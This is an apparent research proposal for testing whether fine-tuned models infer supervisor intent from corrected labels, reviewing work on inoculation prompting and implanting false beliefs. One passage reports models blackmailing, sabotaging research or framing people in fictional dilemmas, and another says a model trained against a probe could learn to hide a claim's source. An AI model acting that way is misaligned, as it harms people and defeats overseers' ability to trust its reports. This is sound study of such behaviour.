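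In the consistent conditions, all 200 labels follow the rounding method. In the scattered conditions, researchers shuffle the same deviations among the problems. Rounding lowers the answer to the problem above by 5 cents and the answer to the one with 30 items at $3.33 by 21 cents. If those two swap deviations, their labels become $111.84 and $89.86. The deviations are the same overall, but they no longer follow from the problems they are attached to. All the labels would still be slightly too low, and a student could learn this, so researchers should also record how often it gives other low answers.

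Every training prompt also contains one of three notes:

- The *deliberate* note: "Where the two methods give different prices, head office wants the prices shown here."
- The *mistake* note: "Where the two methods give different prices, the prices shown here are wrong."
- The *uninformative* note: "Where the two methods give different prices, the gap is usually a few cents."

None of the notes reveals which method the labels follow, so the student has to learn that from the labels.

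The last factor is the student's prior over the two methods. In the neutral version, the prompt adds that about half of all firms use each method. The other version omits this sentence, and the student would presumably default to the exact method. Researchers should check both priors on the untrained student, which should give the rounded-down answer about half the time in the neutral version and rarely in the other.

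After training, the student answers new problems without a note. Researchers sort its answers by whether they match the rounding method, the exact method or neither.

### What each account predicts

Four accounts of why students drop errors make different predictions about this experiment. On the averaging account, unsystematic errors cancel out and consistent ones survive. On the representation account, the student drops whatever it can't express. On the form-only account, it learns the format of an answer and takes the content from its prior. On the intent account, it infers what the supervisor wants.

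The table shows the predicted share of rounded-down answers on new problems after training on consistent labels.

| Note | Prior | Averaging | Limits of representation | Form only | Inferring intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Against the rule | High | High if the student can express the rule | Low | High |
| Uninformative | Against the rule | High | High if the student can express the rule | Low | Uncertain |
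| Mistake | Against the rule | High | High if the student can express the rule | Low | Low |
| Deliberate | Neutral | High | High if the student can express the rule | About half | High |
| Uninformative | Neutral | High | High if the student can express the rule | About half | High |
| Mistake | Neutral | High | High if the student can express the rule | About half | Below half |

One entry is uncertain because, without a useful note, the student can't tell whether the rule is deliberate.

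Only the intent account predicts that the notes will affect the student's answers. The most telling condition combines the mistake note with a neutral prior. If the labels are wrong and there are only two methods, the firm must want the exact method. A student that reasoned this way would move away from the answers it had trained on and round down less than half the time, whereas ordinary fine-tuning pushes it towards those answers.

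The two notes also give a fairer measure of discrimination. Correction uptake is measured in the deliberate condition and error adoption in the mistake condition. The labels are the same in both, so a student can't score well just because the correction was easier to learn than the error.

All four accounts predict little change on new problems after training on scattered labels, because there is no rule to apply. These conditions check that the student ignores ordinary noise. They could also test intent if researchers repeat some of the training problems. The student should reproduce the odd prices under the deliberate note, since head office could have agreed them individually, but not under the mistake note.

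Even a large difference between notes might come from a crude habit, such as copying labels whenever the prompt contains a word like "wants". Some test notes should therefore use wording that suggests the opposite of their meaning. For example, "The clerk deliberately ignored head office" contains "deliberately" although the labels aren't what the firm wants, while "Head office adopted this method by mistake and now requires it" contains "by mistake" although the labels are what the firm wants.

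### Notes can change learning for other reasons

The description attached to training data can change what a model learns from it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. The training answers were the same as in training without the instruction, so the instruction caused the difference.

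Their explanation, which doesn't involve intent, is that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. They also tried similar instructions to limit the harm from training on insecure code. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention them did not.

In the billing experiment, this could reverse the expected result. If a deliberate note led the student to round down, the labels might be less surprising, and the student would then learn less that carried over to tests without the note. This effect could cancel out a real response to intent.

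Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) sketches a model that helps estimate the size of the problem. Training under a prompt changes behaviour under that prompt, and some fraction $k$ of the change carries over to use without it. Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and an untrained student rounds down 2% of the time. If one note raises this to 40% before training, then training to 100% adds 60 points under the note and 30 without it, so the final rate without the note is 32%. If another note leaves the starting rate at 2%, training adds 98 points under the note and 49 without it, so the final rate without the note is 51%. These invented numbers show how two notes could produce a 19-point gap even if the student infers nothing about intent.

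Researchers should measure how much each note changes the untrained student's answers and choose notes with similar effects, because a prompt may not have the effect its wording suggests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that several training prompts often failed to bring out the trait they described, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests.

A student can also learn to round down only when it sees the training note. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization and find that even arbitrary fixed prompts can cause it. They suggest using many rephrasings of the prompt, which sometimes restores the desired trait but, according to the paper's forum version, also often weakens the suppression of unwanted traits. The billing experiment should use varied wordings in training, then test every student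 with each kind of note and with none. If a student rounds down only under the note it trained with, it has learned the rule but tied it to that note.

### What matched problems can show

The neutral version depends on comparing problems that differ almost only in what the student expects. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison carefully in *MemoReason*. They wrote 1,200 questions about Wikipedia passages, then made ten versions of each in which invented names, dates and numbers replaced the real ones. The reasoning stayed the same. For instance, if a passage gave the number of injured people, the number of dead and the total, the invented numbers still had to add up.

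All nine models tested were less accurate on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop on any one type of question was 15.7 points.

The models rarely recalled the real answers. Only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to these reasoning questions matched the answer to the original question, so familiar material seems to help models reason in some way other than recall. In the billing experiment, a student that fails to round down hasn't necessarily returned to standard arithmetic, so researchers should count exact answers separately from other errors.

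Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. A mixture of real and invented facts seems to create conflicts that a wholly invented passage avoids. Inventing the whole firm would therefore be safer for the neutral version of the billing experiment than attaching an unfamiliar rule to a well-known company.

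Such matching takes a lot of work. An AI agent drafted the questions and rules, but people had to correct almost half of the question-and-answer pairs, and the annotation took about 200 hours. Billing problems should be easier to match because a program can calculate both answers.

Final answers can also hide how a student reached them. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked models to work out the consequences of imaginary changes to the world and scored the steps of their explanations. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62%, and models often drifted from the imagined premise. A billing student could likewise round down the discounted price but then calculate the sales tax exactly. Its final answer would match neither method, but its written steps would show that it had partly learned the rule.

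### Controls

Before training, researchers should state the rule and ask the student to use it. If the student rounds down on fewer than, say, 95% of the problems, low uptake after training could be a failure of arithmetic. A student that passes can apply the rule, so its low uptake is unlikely to come from a strict limit on what it can represent.

A second check is to put the labeled examples and the note in the prompt, with no training. The student might follow the labels under the deliberate note and reject them under the mistake note, yet treat both the same after fine-tuning. That would mean the student can distinguish the notes, but this ability doesn't affect what it learns from fine-tuning.

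The test needs new problems, including some that the rule doesn't cover, such as retail receipts that the firm calculates exactly.

Each condition needs several training runs with different random seeds, because Harris and colleagues found that three of nine otherwise identical runs kept an old habit. To reduce chance differences, runs under different notes should use the same problems in the same order, much as Mao and colleagues gave two checkpoints identical solutions and rewards. Each condition also needs a baseline version with no corrections, as when Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared revisions made with and without feedback.

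#### Varying the number of corrections

A single result at 200 corrections can't show whether the student rejects the rule or needs more examples. Researchers could use 0, 20, 50, 200 and 500 corrections, always among 1,000 problems, and plot uptake against the number of corrections.

If students average over their labels, the curves for the deliberate and mistake notes should rise together. If they infer intent, the curves should separate as they learn what the labels have in common. A mistake-note curve that starts low and later climbs would suggest that enough repetition can override the note. If uptake stayed low under every note, even with 500 corrections and a student that passed the ability check, the form-only account would look more plausible.

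#### Reversing the rule

Once the student has learned the rule, the firm could abandon it. Researchers would first announce the change in a document that contains no billing labels, for example one stating that head office has returned to the exact method. A student that connected the rule to the firm's wishes should stop rounding down after reading the document, while one that had only learned a pattern would need new examples to change its behavior.

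Researchers could then train on new labels and count how many it takes to undo the rule. If a student needs 500 labels to learn to round down and only 20 to return to exact arithmetic, its prior is probably still strong. The neutral version helps check this, since learning and unlearning should take similar numbers of labels in that version.

### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose researchers want to tell 60% uptake from 70%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is about

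$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3\right]}{(0.7-0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

Answers from the same trained student aren't independent, however. If a run happens to learn the rule, it will probably apply it to most of the test problems. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between answers from one run, and $m$ the number of test problems per run. The number of runs needed in each condition is then

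$$n\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

| Typical difference between runs | $\rho$ | Runs needed, 100 problems each | Runs needed, 1,000 problems each |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 percentage points | 0.01 | 8 | 4 |
| About 15 percentage points | 0.1 | 39 | 36 |
| Every run learns the rule fully or not at all | 1 | 353 | 353 |

Extra test problems hardly help when runs differ a lot. With 39 runs per condition, the 12 conditions would need 468 runs, which is feasible for small models but expensive for large ones.

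Most of the predictions are further apart than 60% and 70%. Telling 20% from 80% takes about seven runs per condition, even if each run learns the rule fully or not at all, although the formula is only approximate for so few runs. A sensible plan would be to start with the deliberate and mistake notes on consistent labels, and run the other conditions only if the first results justify it.

### Evidence from implanted beliefs

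Nobody seems to have run this whole experiment, but research on implanting false beliefs covers parts of it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that all treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) implanted 24 false claims this way, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They judged belief by whether the model used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally like a true statement.

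The claims ranged from recent events the model couldn't know about to an inverse cube law of gravity. Models adopted most of them and usually defended them through four rounds of debate with another model, though claims that contradicted basic science were less robust. The probability the untrained model assigned to a claim was a good predictor of how well the training worked, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures.

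Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most. Larger models believed the claims at least as much as smaller ones. So a strong prior increases the data needed to teach a consistent deviation from it but usually doesn't prevent the model from learning it, which fits the averaging account better than the form-only one. However, the training used about 20 million tokens per claim, far more than 200 billing labels would provide.

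#### Telling the model that the documents are false

Slocum and colleagues also tested something close to the mistake note. They began every document with a statement that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in the least plausible claims but had little or no effect on the others. A longer warning that identified the false parts worked no better on the more plausible claims. The models easily recognised the warning when the researchers asked them directly whether to trust the documents.

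This is fairly strong evidence against the intent account for this kind of training, since the models understood the warning but mostly learned the claims anyway. The warning did help when a claim conflicted with the models' prior, so a mistake note might work on the ordinary billing problems and fail on the neutral ones, where the intent account's prediction is most distinctive.

Training did fail to implant the belief when conversations included a system prompt that called the claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned to play a role and kept its ordinary beliefs. Conditionalization is another possible explanation, because they removed the system prompt for the test. But it can't fully explain the result, because they had also put simple warnings in conversations, and the model still came to believe plausible claims.

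#### One model that accepts many claims

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They used up to 10,000 false claims, each with a matching true one, and tested the model on claims it hadn't seen. On simple questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model treated 9% of new claims as its own knowledge before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

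A response counted only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt. The untrained model sometimes followed the claims too, but nearly always named the prompt as its source. For a billing rule, mentioning the source would be acceptable, and "this firm rounds down" might be a better reason than a false belief about arithmetic. Researchers should record whether a student follows the rule and what reason it gives.

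The results suggest that training can make a model much more willing to act against its prior, even on claims it has never seen. But a model that accepts whatever appears in the tags would also accept the supervisor's mistakes, so its discrimination could be near zero.

### Whether stated reasons help

A supervisor can also explain why it wants a behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers thought its safety training hadn't covered such situations well, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from AI characters in dramatic stories. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

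The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well, but this had only a small effect, reducing misbehaviour to 15%. When they used responses in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The advantage remained when the datasets had the same number of examples.

Three million tokens of ethical advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. In the smaller dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and the model gave them advice based on Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act. The quality of the explanations seemed crucial. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better.

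These results fit the intent account, because the student can learn from the reasons what the supervisor wants beyond the examples. But other explanations are possible. The plain demonstrations may have contained little new, because they were the model's own responses with the bad ones removed, and the model already behaved well in most cases. The reasons also changed the training text, giving the model a way of thinking to imitate. And a model's prior may partly favour good behaviour, whereas it would not favour an arbitrary billing rule.

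The billing experiment could separate some of these explanations by adding a reason to each label without changing the answer. Suppose the firm rounds down because it never wants customers to lose part of a cent. A control group would get an equally long sentence about the firm's history. Higher uptake with the reason would be useful to know, but a case that the labels don't cover would be a better test.

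Refunds are such a case. For 50 returned items at $2.241 each, the rounding rule gives $112.00. The firm's reason for the rule suggests rounding in the customer's favour, to $2.25 an item, for a refund of $112.50. A student that had learned only the rule would answer $112.00. One that had understood the reason would answer $112.50, which breaks the rule but matches what the supervisor wants.

Documents may be a good way to supply such reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and the rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%. The documents didn't describe the test scenarios, and in separate experiments the benefits of training on the constitution survived later reinforcement learning. Models also learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same material presented as conversations.

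### Knowing a rule and following it

A student that answers $112.05 may never have learned the rounding rule, or it may have learned the rule and then either decided it was a mistake or failed to apply it. More examples might help in the first case, while the other two may require a better explanation of what the firm wants.

The simplest way to tell the two readings apart is to ask the student both "What would this firm charge?" and "What should the invoice show?" A student that answers $112.00 to the first and $112.05 to the second knows the rule but doesn't follow it. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on the constitution, which gave different answers about what Claude believed and what they themselves believed.

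Probes could add evidence when a student's words are unreliable. A probe is usually a simple classifier that predicts some piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers could train one to detect whether the student has calculated the rounded price of $2.24 while it writes an answer based on $2.241. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that probes could detect some of a small model's reasoning mistakes before it wrote the first step of its solution.

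Other probes are meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. Sutradhar and Roger used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the lens output while the model responded. When the prompt contained a false claim, the original model's count was well above normal, but the trained model's count was about the same as for a true claim. In the billing experiment, this method could help show whether a student that rounds down still treats the result as an error.

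Probe results are easy to overinterpret. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes classified false claims as true even when the claims appeared only in the prompt, and models prompted this way often abandoned the claims when challenged. A stricter probe could separate most implanted claims from genuine knowledge, but it may have picked up a quirk of the training documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

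Training on a narrow topic can also affect a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such traces are easy to find, and Slocum and colleagues could detect an implanted topic even while the model read unrelated web pages. A probe might therefore respond to a student's training on invoices, whether or not the student accepts the rule. Researchers should test any billing probe on students trained under the mistake note and on students trained with scattered labels, because both groups have seen the same kind of material.

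The probe also has to stay out of training. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to penalise their model for mentioning the tags, including in its reasoning. The model's belief scores rose, but the researchers trusted those scores less, because the model could have learned to hide the source of a claim without believing it more. The same problem would arise if developers rewarded a student for appearing to accept a correction. Even a probe that nobody trains against can show only that the student has the information. To learn whether the student uses it, researchers have to look at its answers, or change the activation and check whether the answer changes.
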